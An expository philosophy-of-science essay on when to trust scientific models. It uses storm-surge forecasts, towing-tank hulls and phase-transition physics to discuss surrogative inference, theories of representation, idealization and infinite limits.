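# When to Trust a Scientific Model: Idealization, Adequacy for Purpose, Robustness and Proofs about Models

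## Models, targets and the question of trust

A scientific model is an object, a set of equations or a computer program that scientists study in order to learn about something else. Engineers tow a scale model of a hull through a tank to find out how powerful an engine a liner needs. Epidemiologists simulate an epidemic on a computer before they advise a government about a real one. The part or aspect of the world they want to learn about is the model's target system. Most models misdescribe their targets, often by design, yet scientists and governments rely on them. Philosophers of science have asked what justifies that reliance.

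### A storm-surge forecast

A storm surge is the local rise in the sea caused by a hurricane's winds and low air pressure as it nears a coast. The philosopher of science Wendy Parker uses surge forecasting as an example several times. Her *Model Evaluation* (2020) describes a computer model whose developers want forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center to be able to predict, over 48 hours, whether the surge at particular places will exceed hazardous levels fixed beforehand. The target system is the sea along that coast during the storm. Yu, Byrne and colleagues explain in *Storm surge modelling* that such models generally rest on the two-dimensional shallow-water equations, which yield a water level and a velocity. The equations are two-dimensional because they average the flow from the surface to the seabed. The sea in the model therefore has one depth and one horizontal velocity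 at each point, whereas the currents in a real sea differ between top and bottom.

Suppose the danger level at some harbour is a surge of 2.5 metres, and a run of the program gives a peak of 2.8 metres. The statement that the surge peaks at 2.8 metres in the model is a model result. Such a statement holds in the model, whether someone has derived, computed or measured it there. The forecaster wants a statement about the target, the actual harbour, that the surge there will pass 2.5 metres tomorrow night. The step from the model result to the claim about the target is a surrogative inference. The term goes back to Swoyer (1991), who studied in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning* how people reason directly about a representation to draw conclusions about what it depicts.

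Turning a model result into a claim about the harbour takes more than replacing the word "model" with "harbour". Yu and colleagues note that some surge models leave out the tide and calculate only the rise and fall that wind and air pressure cause. A harbour master who wants to know whether water will come over the quay has to add the tide from another source, since 2.8 metres of surge at low tide may leave the quay dry. Nguyen and Frigg, in *Scientific Representation* (2022), speak of translating model results into claims about the target, and the translation can be hard work. Roman Frigg and Stephan Hartmann, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, give the example of a ship model at a scale of 1:100. An engineer who measures the water resistance on the model cannot simply multiply by a hundred to get the resistance on the ship, because the two quantities have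 a complicated nonlinear relation that takes a separate study to find.

### True in the model, true of the target

Two questions are now on the table. What follows in the model? And does it hold of the target? Nguyen and Frigg have an example in which the mathematics is short enough to show how far apart the answers can lie. A stunt planner wants a car to jump across a half-open drawbridge and needs the minimum speed at take-off. The planner imagines two inclined planes facing each other across a gap, and a perfect sphere that runs up one of them in a vacuum, with gravity as the only force. Let the bridge have length l and let each of its two leaves rise to an angle α. The gap between the tips is then l(1 − cos α). A sphere that leaves the first tip at speed v comes back to the same height after a horizontal distance of v² sin 2α / g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It just reaches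 the second tip when the two lengths are equal, so that

v = √( g l (1 − cos α) / sin 2α ).

For a bridge of 60 metres and an angle of 30 degrees, this comes to about 9.5 metres per second, or 34 kilometres per hour. Anyone who accepts Newtonian mechanics and the description of the scene has to accept that number.

But that figure describes a sphere in a vacuum. It applies to the car only if air resistance, the car's length, its suspension and other such factors make little difference, and further algebra on the formula cannot show that they do. Nguyen and Frigg also imagine that someone has measured the angle wrongly and that the real angle is twice the one in the model. The derivation for 30 degrees is still correct, but at 60 degrees the formula requires 18.4 metres per second, about 66 kilometres per hour, so a driver who trusted the first figure would fall into the Thames.

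This is why philosophers distinguish truth in a model from truth. It is true in the planner's model that a sphere moves up an inclined plane, but false of Tower Bridge, where there is no such sphere. The two notions coincide for the hull in the towing tank, because the hull is a real object that really meets a certain resistance, but the engineer is interested in the liner. We can derive what holds in a set of equations and measure what holds of a hull in a tank, but neither result alone settles anything about the target.

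Storm forecasters face the same gap in practice. US forecasters use a surge model called SLOSH. According to the educational site Hurricanes: Science and Society, single SLOSH runs in forecast mode are of little use for evacuation decisions, because errors in the storm's predicted track can cause huge errors in the surge. The program may solve its equations correctly for a track the storm doesn't take. Since 2009 forecasters have therefore had sets of runs with varied tracks, intensities and sizes, which give them a probability, such as a 30 percent chance of at least 8 feet of surge. That percentage is also derived from a set of runs, so it is a fair estimate of the chance for a real town only if the storms in the set cover what the real storm might do, in roughly the right proportions.

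Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound when it is valid and its premises are true. Contessa, in *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*, adapts these terms to models. A surrogative inference is valid, roughly, if the user's interpretation of the model licenses it, and sound if it is valid and its conclusion is true of the target. His example is a 1930s map of the London Underground. The inference from this map that no direct train runs between Euston and Oxford Circus is valid, but it is no longer sound because the Victoria Line now connects them. A traveller who knows the network's history can still use the map for many journeys, as long as she does not infer from a missing line that there is no train. She trusts some inferences from the map and not others, so it would be odd to ask whether she trusts the map itself.

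### Hulls, equations, programs and curves

There are several kinds of model. A physical model is a material object, such as the hull in the tank. A mathematical model is a set of equations and the simplified system they describe, such as the sphere and its two planes. A computational model is a procedure, now usually a computer program, whose steps stand for changes in the target, such as the surge model. A data model is a corrected and tidied version of raw observations, such as the smooth curve an astronomer draws through a planet's recorded positions after throwing out the faulty ones. As Frigg and Hartmann point out, scientists usually test theories against data models rather than the raw record, so a comparison between "the model" and "the data" is often a comparison between two models.

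Even with a physical model, which nobody has to imagine, scientists still have to argue from the model to its target. The San Francisco Bay Model is an example. In the 1950s John Reber convinced many Californians that damming the bay would solve the state's water shortage. His opponents persuaded lawmakers otherwise, partly by building a model, a story that Weisberg (2013) uses to introduce his account of modelling in *Simulation and Similarity*. The US Army Corps of Engineers built a concrete replica of the bay and let water flow through it. When they tested Reber's plan, the water stagnated and the hoped-for freshwater lakes did not form, according to the University of Pennsylvania magazine Omnia. But the replica differed from the bay in more than size. Electronic Design gives its scale as 1:1000 horizontally and 1:100 vertically, which makes every underwater slope ten times too steep,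 and Pacific Standard's *The Fitness of Physical Models* mentions that the builders turned the river delta by 45 degrees to fit it into the building.

Many of the hardest cases in this literature involve climate models. A climate model is a computer program that divides the Earth into a grid of cells and calculates, step by step through time, how heat, air and water move through the atmosphere, ocean, biosphere and cryosphere (the planet's snow and ice). The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Climate models* lists these as the four components of the climate system. The program represents processes too small for the grid, such as the growth of a single cloud, with parameterizations, which are simplified formulas that estimate the overall effect of those processes from conditions in the cell.

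### Evidence and the likelihood ratio

If derivation cannot carry a model result over to the target, evidence has to. Bayesian confirmation theory is a widely used account of what evidence does. It represents a person's confidence in a hypothesis H as a probability, and on this account an observation E supports H when E is more probable if H is true than if H is false:

P(E | H) > P(E | not-H).

The likelihood ratio is the first of these probabilities divided by the second, and it measures how strongly E counts for H. The odds of H are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives this rule from the definition of conditional probability.

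Let H be the hypothesis that the surge model, as the forecasters at our harbour use it, is right about the danger level nine times in ten. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the only alternative is that it is right half the time. A forecaster who has no idea which is true starts at odds of 1 to 1. If the model is then right about a storm, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, the new odds are 1.8 to 1, and her probability for H rises from 50 to about 64 percent. But if the storm was so weak that a bad model was just as likely as a good one to be right, the ratio is 1 and her probability stays at 50 percent.

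Evidence can strongly support a model's reliability and still leave it in doubt. The same encyclopedia entry illustrates the difference between support and high probability with figures for Americans alive on 1 January 2000. Learning that a randomly chosen one of them was 75 or older multiplies the odds that this person died during the year by about ten. But the probability of death rises only from 0.9 to 8.2 percent, because it was so low at the start.

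Cases like the surge model have a further difficulty of their own. People with different opinions about H can often agree on how probable the evidence is if H is true. It is harder to agree on how probable the evidence is if H is false, because a model can be unreliable in many ways and the coin in the example was invented. If the developers adjusted the program until it matched the storms of the last ten years, we would expect it to match those storms whether or not it will do well in the next one. Much of the argument about trust in models is about how probable the evidence would be if H were false.

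### Why "is the model true?" is usually the wrong question

If H is the hypothesis that everything the model assumes about its target is true, the forecaster's odds for H are zero. She knows that the real sea is not the same from top to bottom and that it does not stop at the edge of the grid, which in SLOSH does not extend to the open ocean, according to Hurricanes: Science and Society. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero, so no evidence can raise her odds. Frigg and Hartmann count this as a challenge to Bayesian philosophy of science, because strongly idealized models are everywhere and it is unclear how anyone could have a positive degree of belief in one.

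Parker's solution is to change the hypothesis. She made the case for climate models in *Confirmation and adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009) and put it most bluntly in the title of a conference abstract, *Let’s not confirm (or falsify) our models* (2017). On some accounts a model is a structure or an object, so it can't be true or false. Those who treat a model as one large hypothesis about the target usually know from the outset that it is false, so there is little point in testing it. In *Model Evaluation* she also worries that if a good fit with observations "confirmed the model", the model would gain general credibility and its users would come to trust its other results too. A surge model with an excellent record on peak water levels may be wrong about the current near the seabed, which its equations average away.

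Whether a model is approximately true, rather than exactly true, depends on which quantities must be close to the target's, how close, and for what purpose. Nguyen and Frigg observe that an error of 5 millimetres is superb in an architect's model and disastrous in a model of a molecule. Once a scientist has specified the quantities, margin and purpose, the question is no longer about the truth of the model as a whole. Parker leaves room for several better questions. A scientist can test whether the model resembles the target in a stated respect, whether a particular disputed assumption is true, or whether the model is adequate for a purpose. Adequacy means, roughly, that these users, working in this way and in these circumstances, can do the job with the model. Truth still has a place, because the claim that the surge will pass 2.5 metres is true or false, and so is the hypothesis that the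 forecasters' calls are right nine times in ten.

The question of trust divides into narrower questions. What makes a model hull or a set of equations represent one particular thing, and what justifies using it to draw conclusions about that thing? Why do false assumptions so often help, and when do they do harm? What should physicists believe when they use two contradictory models of the same system? Can anyone verify or validate a model of a system that is open to outside influences? What does adequacy for a purpose require?

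Other questions concern the evidence. Why believe a simulation whose equations nobody can solve by hand? Does a model's fit to the data count as evidence if the modellers tuned the model to get it, and what test would a bad model probably fail? If a dozen models agree, is each one separate evidence, or do they agree because they share an assumption? How far can a small error in the form of the equations throw off a forecast? Does a result that holds in the laboratory also hold outside it? Lastly, some researchers propose to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe relative to a model of the world. How certain could such a proof make us that the system is safe in the world itself?

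## How a model represents its target

Someone can make one thing represent another just by deciding that it does. In *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation*, Callender and Cohen give the example of a diner who decides that the salt shaker will represent Madagascar. They think models work the same way, so that a drawing represents a bridge because the people who make or use it decide that it does. They leave the hard part, explaining how a thought can be about anything at all, to the philosophy of mind.

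But nobody can learn about Madagascar by studying a salt shaker, whereas an engineer can learn about a liner by studying a model hull. Contessa objects that Callender and Cohen have confused scientific representation with denotation, the relation between a name and its bearer. *Re-inflating the Conception of Scientific Representation* similarly distinguishes symbols, which stand for things by convention, from models, which people use to gain knowledge. Boesch, in *There Is a Special Problem of Scientific Representation*, adds that a scientific community establishes what a model represents through its practice, and that a private decision is not enough. He calls this licensing, and his example is the Lotka-Volterra model, a pair of equations for the numbers of predators and prey.

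Callender and Cohen reply that similarity and the like affect how useful a representation is, but not whether something is a representation. An upturned right hand is useful for showing someone where a town in Michigan lies because it has roughly the shape of the state. A left hand could also represent Michigan, but less conveniently. Callender and Cohen may be right about the word "represent", but someone deciding whether to rely on a model still wants to know why the hull is informative and the shaker is not, even if we call that a practical question.

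In the May 2026 revision of their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Nguyen and Frigg list the conditions that an account of representation should meet. It should explain how we can learn about a target by studying its model, which is called surrogative inference. It should allow for misrepresentation, since a bad model of the atom is still a model of the atom. It should also capture the direction of representation, since a photograph represents the cracks in an aeroplane's wing but the wing does not represent the photograph. It should make sense of models that have no target, such as a model of the ether or of a ship that nobody builds. Finally, it should explain how mathematics applies to physical things, since many models are mathematical.

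### Similarity

Similarity alone does not make one thing a model of another. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that if the hull is similar to the liner, the liner is also similar to the hull, yet the liner does not represent the hull. Everything is similar to itself too, but things do not usually represent themselves. Moreover, any two things are alike in some respect. Counting only the relevant respects is not enough to solve the problem, as Hilary Putnam's example of an ant shows. The ant crawls across sand and happens to leave a trail that looks like Winston Churchill. It has never seen Churchill and did not mean to draw him, so Putnam denied that it had made a picture of him.

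Error is an even bigger problem for the view that a model represents only what it resembles in the relevant respects. On this view, a model that gets those respects wrong doesn't represent its target at all, so it can't misrepresent it.

Ronald Giere responded to this by including the scientist in his account. In his later work, someone uses a model to represent part of the world for some purpose, and does so by proposing a theoretical hypothesis, a statement that the model and the target are similar in certain respects and to certain degrees. The hypothesis can be false, which allows for misrepresentation, and the scientist's use of the model determines which of the two represents the other. Nguyen and Frigg object that the scientist's intention is now the only thing connecting the model to its target. Giere allowed that similarity was probably not the only way for models to represent. Poznic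 argues that the usual objections do not refute the older intuition about similarity, and he keeps the thesis that a model represents a target scientifically only if it is similar to it in the relevant respects and to a specific degree. That thesis still has to account for models that are wrong in every respect their users cared about.

Michael Weisberg tried to measure how similar a model is to its target, using an idea from the psychologist Amos Tversky. Users list the features that matter and give each a weight. Leaving out some refinements, the score is

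similarity = shared / (shared + model only + target only),

where each term is the total weight of the features in that group. Take the concrete replica of San Francisco Bay, with its exaggerated slopes. Suppose its users give a weight of 6 to the pattern of the tides, which the replica shares with the bay, and a weight of 1 each to the replica's steep slopes and the bay's gentle ones. The score is 6/8, or 0.75. If they care about the slopes as much as the tides, it falls to 6/18, or 0.33.

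Parker noticed that this way of counting gives no credit for near misses. If a surge model gives a peak of 2.8 metres and the sea rises by 2.7, the two heights are different properties, so they don't count as a shared feature. According to Nguyen and Frigg, Donal Khosrowi proposes that "sharing a feature" can mean having exactly the same feature, having values close to each other, or having features that are themselves similar enough. That seems right, but someone then has to decide how close the values or how similar the features must be.

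### Shared structure

A sphere that exists only in a stunt planner's imagination is nowhere in space, so it is hard to see how it could have a speed, let alone one similar to a car's. Structuralists avoid this difficulty by comparing mathematical structures. They define a structure as a set of objects with relations defined on it, and they consider only which objects stand in which relations, not what the objects are or what the relations mean. An isomorphism pairs each object in one structure with exactly one in another, so that a relation holds between objects in the first exactly when the corresponding relation holds between their partners. If a model is isomorphic to its target, anyone who knows the pairing can turn a truth about one into a truth about the other.

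Isomorphism cannot by itself settle what a model is about, because different things can have the same structure. A pendulum of length l that swings through a small angle θ obeys the first of these equations, and the charge q in a circuit with a coil of inductance L and a capacitor of capacitance C, but no resistance, obeys the second:

θ″ = −(g/l) θ

q″ = −(1/LC) q.

If g/l equals 1/(LC), the pendulum and circuit equations have the same solutions, and the mathematics alone doesn't determine which system a solution describes. Isomorphism is also symmetrical, like similarity. It requires a perfect match, so a model with any structural error would not represent its target.

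Structuralists have therefore proposed looser mappings. A homomorphism preserves relations but can map several objects to one. Bas van Fraassen used embeddings, which match one structure with part of a larger one. Newton da Costa, Steven French and others prefer partial isomorphisms, which leave open whether some relations hold. These mappings can handle a model that leaves things out, but it is less clear whether they can handle one that distorts them. For example, the Newtonian model of the solar system treats the Sun as a perfect sphere, whereas the real Sun is a ball of hot gas without a sharp surface.

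Structuralists also have to explain what the model's structure maps onto, since a set with relations is a mathematical object and a population of rabbits is made of rabbits. Patrick Suppes answered that it maps onto a data model, such as a table of counts. But then the biologist seems to have represented her table and not the rabbits. Van Fraassen replied that for the person using the model, there is no practical difference between representing the table and representing the rabbits. He also came to hold that nothing represents anything unless someone uses, makes or takes it to do so. A structuralist who accepts this can say that a scientist proposes an isomorphism and may be mistaken about it, much as Giere's scientist may be mistaken about a similarity.

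Suárez (2003), in *Scientific Representation: Against Similarity and Isomorphism*, distinguished the means of representation, which are the relations people use when they reason with a model, from its constituents, which are whatever makes the model a representation. He argued that similarity and isomorphism are common but not universal means, and that neither is a constituent. He thought weaker versions of the similarity and isomorphism theories might succeed, but only if they stopped trying to explain representation without mentioning scientists' purposes. Giere's and van Fraassen's user-based versions meet this condition, and keep similarity and isomorphism only as a standard of accuracy or a style of representing.

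### Starting from inference

Chakravartty (2010), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, calls theories of similarity and mapping informational, because they concern objective relations between model and target. He contrasts them with functional theories, which start from what people do with models. R. I. G. Hughes described three of these activities: denotation, demonstration and interpretation. The stunt planner lets a sphere denote a car, demonstrates how fast the sphere must go to clear the gap, and interprets the result as a speed for the car. Hughes said little about what interpretation involves, although a mistake at that step could kill the driver. He offered the scheme only as a way to gain some insight into a model, not as a definition of representation.

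Suárez's own account is deliberately minimal. A represents B only if users direct A at B, which is roughly what he means by A's "representational force", and A allows them to draw specific inferences about B. The inferences may be false, so the account allows for misrepresentation. Contessa objects that it doesn't explain how the inferences arise. Suárez replies that representation has no hidden nature for a theory to uncover, just as some philosophers think truth has none. He may be right, but his reply doesn't help a forecaster decide which inferences to draw.

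Contessa fills the gap with an interpretation, in which the user takes each relevant object, property and relation in the model to denote one in the target. This works well for his example, a map of the London Underground. But Nguyen and Frigg describe a map whose users take green to mean forest, although the area no longer has any trees. As Elay Shech has objected, green cannot then denote a property of the target, because the target doesn't have it. José Díez's version avoids this problem because it requires only that users intend the parts of a model to stand for parts of the target, and they can intend this even when the target has no such part.

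In 2022, Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord proposed a more ambitious theory, that a model represents a target if and only if it has scientifically justified consequences that answer questions about the target. Nguyen and Frigg list the theory's requirements for justification, which the surge forecast can illustrate. The conclusion must answer a relevant question, such as whether the harbour will flood. The forecaster must have interpreted the parts of the model suitably and supplied measured values for the storm. The result of 2.8 metres must follow within the model, and nothing may undercut the inference from that result to the real harbour, as forgetting the tide would.

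This makes trust part of the definition of representation. The definition may also presuppose representation, because calling a number in the program the wind speed off this coast already seems to specify what the number denotes. Khalifa and his co-authors are confident that they can avoid this problem, but Lorenzo Sartori argued in 2026 that they struggle to.

### From a model hull to a ship

Nguyen and Frigg develop their own account using the example of a model ship tested in a towing tank. Suppose a 180-metre liner has to travel at 20 knots, and the shipbuilder has a 1:100 model, 1.8 metres long. William Froude, the nineteenth-century engineer whose method Nguyen and Frigg follow, divided a ship's resistance into two main parts. Frictional resistance comes from dragging the hull's surface through the water, and wave-making resistance comes from the waves the hull creates as it pushes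 water aside.

Froude found that a ship and its model make the same pattern of waves when their speeds are in proportion to the square roots of their lengths:

V(model) / V(ship) = √(1/100) = 1/10.

The shipbuilder should therefore tow the model at 2 knots. This gives the model the same Froude number as the ship, V/√(gL), where V is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and L is hull length. When the Froude numbers match, wave-making resistance is proportional to the amount of water each hull displaces. Displacement grows with the cube of length, so the ship, which is 100 times as long as the model, has a million times its wave-making resistance.

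Friction does not follow this rule. It depends on the water's viscosity, and the flow along the two hulls corresponds only if they have the same Reynolds number, VL/ν, where ν is the kinematic viscosity. The model moves at a tenth of the ship's speed and has a hundredth of its length, so in the same water its Reynolds number is a thousand times too small. To match the ship's, the shipbuilder would have to tow the model at 2,000 knots, but then the waves would be badly wrong, so no single speed reproduces both the waves and the friction.

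Froude therefore worked out friction separately. He dragged planks of various lengths and finishes through a tank at Torquay and arrived at the formula

friction = f S V^1.825,

where S is the wetted area and f depends on the roughness and length of the surface. Suppose the model meets a resistance of 1.5 newtons at 2 knots, and the formula puts its friction at 1.0. That leaves 0.5 for the waves, which becomes 500,000 newtons for the ship. The ship has 10,000 times the wetted area and 10 times the speed, so with the same f its friction is about 670,000 newtons. The total is about 1.17 million. Multiplying the whole 1.5 newtons by a million would give 1.5 million, more than a quarter too much, and multiplying it by the scale of the model would give 150. In practice the shipbuilder would also have to adjust f, because the ship is longer than the model and may be rougher. Computers have not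 made the step to full size easy: Vasilev, Kalajdžić and Ponkratov (2025), in *CFD approach to full-scale resistance*, still describe it as a particular difficulty in simulating ship resistance.

Froude's rule for the waves is an example of what Nguyen and Frigg call a key. Their DEKI account is named after its four conditions: denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. The model denotes the liner. It exemplifies certain features, meaning that it has them and draws attention to them, as a paint shop's swatch exemplifies its colour but not its rectangular shape. A key converts those features into others, here a small resistance into a large one. The user then imputes at least one of the converted features to the target by claiming that the liner will meet that resistance.

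In DEKI, a model is an object together with an interpretation, which pairs some of the object's features with features of the kind of thing under study. The object need not look like a ship to be a ship model. A barrel becomes one once someone treats its front as a bow. The economist Bill Phillips and his colleague Walter Newlyn built a machine of tanks and pipes in which flowing water stood for flowing money. A model of a ship that was never built is still a ship model under this definition, but it denotes no ship.

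Millson and Risjord object that DEKI cannot separate justified inferences from unjustified ones. A shipbuilder who multiplies everything by a hundred also has a key, and meets all four conditions as well as Froude did. Frigg and Nguyen (2022) defend the account against this charge in *DEKI and the Mislocation of Justification*. Their book already contains the material for an answer, which is that DEKI explains what a user claims about a target by means of a model, and the reasons for believing the claim have to come from elsewhere. I think this is a fair reply about representation, but it also means that meeting the four conditions is no reason to trust a model. For the liner, the reasons for believing the claim come from Froude's observations of waves and planks.

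### Representing a target accurately

Callender and Cohen illustrate misrepresentation with the lantern signal from the American Revolution. Paul Revere and Joseph Warren had agreed on one lantern if the British came by land and two if they came by sea. Suppose the British come by sea and Warren hangs only one. Revere reads the signal correctly but forms a false belief, because the signal represents the British as coming by land when they are coming by sea.

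On the DEKI account, a model is accurate to the extent that the target has the features its users impute to it. Nguyen and Frigg compare the claim that a ship's resistance at 10 knots is 11.657 × 10⁴ newtons with the claim that it lies between 9 × 10⁴ and 12 × 10⁴ newtons. The second is more likely to be true, but less helpful to someone choosing an engine. A model can also be accurate in some respects and wrong in others. Navigators still use Ptolemy's Earth-centred model because it gives the positions of heavenly bodies in the sky well enough for navigation, although it is wrong about their orbits. Physicists represent the same atomic nucleus with models that contradict each other, so those models cannot all be accurate in every respect.

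A shipbuilder who multiplied the model's drag by a hundred to estimate the liner's would also have represented the liner, but as a ship with so little drag that one man could push it at 20 knots.

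## Idealization, approximation and infinite limits

The friction on the model hull in Froude's tank was wrong for a scaled-down liner, but he could still use the model because he knew about the error and could measure it with planks. Modellers often make false assumptions without any comparable way to measure the error. Whether they can still rely on the results depends on the kind of false assumption and what they know about its effects.

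Philosophers commonly distinguish abstraction, which leaves something out, from idealization, which puts in something false. A description of the hull that does not mention the colour of its paint is an abstraction, because it is incomplete but contains nothing false. The vacuum around the stunt planner's sphere is an idealization. An equation alone does not show which of the two its author had in mind, because leaving out the term for air resistance gives the same equation as setting the resistance to zero. The difference depends on what people infer from the equation. For example, a surge model without a tide is merely incomplete unless the harbour master using it forgets the tide and is misled.

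### Reasons for assuming something false

Galileo studied falling bodies as if there were no air. In 1985 Ernan McMullin named Galilean idealization after him. In this kind of idealization, a scientist makes a problem simple enough to solve, and later improves the model by putting the complications back. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua 2026) goes through McMullin's main example, the model of the hydrogen atom that Niels Bohr published in 1913. Bohr treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy and let the electron orbit it under Newton's laws without radiating energy. From these assumptions he calculated the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of the light hydrogen emits, and his figure agreed with the measured one to three digits.

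Some of the assumptions were easy to correct. A hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as the electron, and letting it move changes the predicted energies by about one part in 1,800. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld replaced Newton's laws with relativistic ones. His version reduces to Bohr's when the electron moves much more slowly than light, and it predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, which Bohr's version did not. McMullin thinks such corrections justify the original simplification, because they show that the result did not depend on it and roughly how much error it introduced.

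Michael Weisberg (2007) counted this as one of three kinds of idealization. In minimalist idealization, a scientist keeps only the main factors that produce a phenomenon and does not plan to restore the rest. An example is the Ising model, a grid of sites, each with a "spin" that points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. Physicists use it to study magnets, although a real magnet contains much more. Users of such a model need evidence that the factors they kept do produce the phenomenon and that the others matter little. In multiple-models idealization, scientists build several models of one system with conflicting assumptions, because no single model is both as accurate and as simple as they would like. Users need a record of success for each model and need to know which one to use for which job.

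### Capsules and ellipsoids

Treating a nucleus as infinitely heavy is an example of taking a limit, in which a scientist lets some quantity grow without end and uses the result for cases where it is merely large. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, pointed out that taking a limit can produce either an approximation or an idealization. He defines an approximation as an inexact description of the target, and an idealization as a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the target.

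One of his examples is a body falling through thin air. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures friction, the speed obeys dv/dt = g − kv, so a body dropped from rest has the speed

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

Early in the fall, the first term, gt, is close to the true speed. If k is 0.1 per second, the true speed after one second is 9.34 metres per second, and gt gives 9.81, about 5 percent too much. Someone who uses v = gt for this body has made an approximation, and they also make an idealization if they go on to imagine a body falling in a vacuum, where v = gt holds exactly.

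That second step can fail. A colony of bacteria grows roughly exponentially. The exponential formula gives fractions of a bacterium, which matters less the larger the colony is. But the formula doesn't describe an ideal colony of infinitely many bacteria, because for such a colony it would reduce to "infinity equals infinity".

Norton's geometrical examples show a subtler failure. Cut a sphere of radius 1 in half and put a cylinder of length a between the halves. The ratio of the resulting capsule's surface area to its volume is

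(2πa + 4π) / (πa + 4π/3).

This is 2.12 when a is 10, 2.01 when a is 100, and it tends to 2. An infinite cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2, so it is a good idealization of a long capsule. Now stretch the original sphere in one direction instead, into an ellipsoid that reaches a distance a on either side of its centre. Its volume is 4πa/3 and its area gets ever closer to π²a, so the ratio tends to

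π²a / (4πa/3) = 3π/4 ≈ 2.36.

Yet as a grows, the ellipsoid also approaches an infinite cylinder of radius 1, whose ratio is 2. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio for a very long ellipsoid would give a value 15 percent too low, and making the ellipsoid longer would not remove the error.

The discrepancy comes from the taper. A thin slice of a long ellipsoid, with radius r, has a ratio of about 2/r, which is 2 in the middle and rises towards the tips. Stretching the ellipsoid also stretches the taper, but in the limit the tips are infinitely far away and only the middle is left. So a limit of properties need not be a property of the limit system. Sometimes there is no limit system. A sphere of radius r has a ratio of 3/r, which tends to zero as r grows, but there is no infinitely large sphere, because all its points would have to lie infinitely far from its centre.

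### Why a finite magnet has no sharp transition

Water boils, and a bar of iron loses its magnetism above a certain temperature. Thermodynamics describes such phase transitions with curves that have jumps, corners or infinite peaks. Statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of matter from its particles, runs into trouble here. It gives a state s of the whole system, with energy H(s), a probability proportional to exp(−H(s)/kT), where T is the temperature and k is now Boltzmann's constant. The sum of these exponentials over all states is the partition function Z, and Z determines the free energy F:

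Z = Σ exp(−H(s)/kT),  F = −kT ln Z.

Physicists obtain the measurable quantities from F by differentiating it. The magnetization, for instance, is the rate at which F changes with the applied magnetic field, apart from a sign. A jump in the magnetization therefore requires a corner in F.

But a finite system's F has no corners. For a magnet of N spins, Z is a sum of 2^N exponentials, one for each state. An exponential is analytic, which means a power series reproduces it around every point, so it has no jumps or corners. Any finite sum of analytic functions is also analytic, so Z is analytic. Because every term is positive, Z is never zero, so its logarithm is analytic too, and therefore so is F.

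A deliberately crude magnet shows what happens as N grows. Suppose that all N spins point up together or down together, and let x be the strength of the field, measured as the energy of one spin in the field divided by kT. Then Z = e^(Nx) + e^(−Nx), and the average magnetization per spin, on a scale from −1 to 1, is

m = tanh(Nx).

With ten spins, a field of 0.01 gives a magnetization of about 0.1, but with 10²³ spins, a field of 10⁻²² gives very nearly 1. The curve is still smooth, but no instrument could distinguish it from a jump. An actual jump appears only when the number of spins is infinite.

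Physicists therefore take the thermodynamic limit, in which the number of particles and the volume both go to infinity while the density stays the same. *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (Butterfield and Bouatta, 2011) reports that the need for this limit was once so unclear that Kramers put it to a vote at a meeting in 1937. In 1952 Yang and Lee treated Z as a function of a complex variable and showed how a singularity can arise. For a finite gas, Z has finitely many zeros, none of them at a physically possible value of the variable. As N grows, the zeros can accumulate near the line of physical values, and in the limit they reach it and F becomes singular there.

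### Batterman's case for the infinite system

Water in a kettle boils even though it contains a finite number of molecules. Craig Callender concluded in 2001 that physicists had taken thermodynamics too seriously, and that a phase transition in a real system only approximates a singularity. Robert Batterman disagrees in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops* (2004). He argues that the difference between two phases is a real physical discontinuity and that describing it faithfully requires a mathematical discontinuity, which statistical mechanics can supply only for infinite N. He rejects the answer that a very steep curve is close enough: "Smooth curves are smooth no matter how sharp they appear."

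Batterman admits that infinite N is often harmless. Away from critical points, where the distinction between two phases disappears, physicists can calculate how far a large finite system departs from the infinite one. He calls such an idealization controllable, like ignoring friction on a slope. At a critical point, the idealization is no longer controllable. Mean field theory, which lets each spin respond only to the average of all the others, implies that the magnetization falls to zero as the square root of the distance from the critical temperature. Experiments give a power of about 0.325 instead of 0.5. If that distance shrinks by a factor of 100, mean field theory predicts that the magnetization falls to a tenth of its value, but in a real magnet it falls only to between a fifth and a quarter. Mean field theory gives the wrong power even with infinite N, so physicists needed a new method,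 renormalization, in addition to the infinite limit.

Batterman's other example is a dripping tap. The equations of fluid flow treat water as a continuum, without molecules. As a drop breaks off, the neck joining it to the rest becomes thinner than every other length in the problem, and its shape just before the break stops depending on the tap. Jens Eggers showed that one can continue the solution through the break without adding molecular detail, as long as one is interested only in lengths well above the size of a molecule. Drops from a tap and drops from a breaking wave then pinch off in the same shape. A simulation of every molecule might reproduce one drop, but it would not by itself explain why the others look the same. Batterman (2008), in *Idealization and modeling*, compares the fluid equations with molecular simulations and concludes that some phenomena cannot be explained without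 the continuum. However, he reports in the earlier paper that when the surrounding fluid is far more viscous than the fluid inside, the shape at the break does depend on how the drop started.

### Limits without infinite kettles

Jeremy Butterfield accepts that physicists need the limit to deduce a true singularity, but denies that the infinite system is physically real. His *Less is Different* (2011) separates the limit of a quantity's values from its value in the infinite system, much as Norton does. In the crude magnet with the field switched off, the magnetization is zero for every finite N, so the limit is zero too, whereas an infinite magnet can stay magnetized at 1 or −1. Butterfield recommends resolving this apparent mystery by considering other quantities, such as the magnetization at any nonzero field, which gets steadily closer to the infinite magnet's value as N grows. Physicists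 can then use infinite N because it is convenient and gives results as accurate as they need. They could not take it literally, since a growing sample of gas would eventually be large enough for gravity and the curvature of space to matter.

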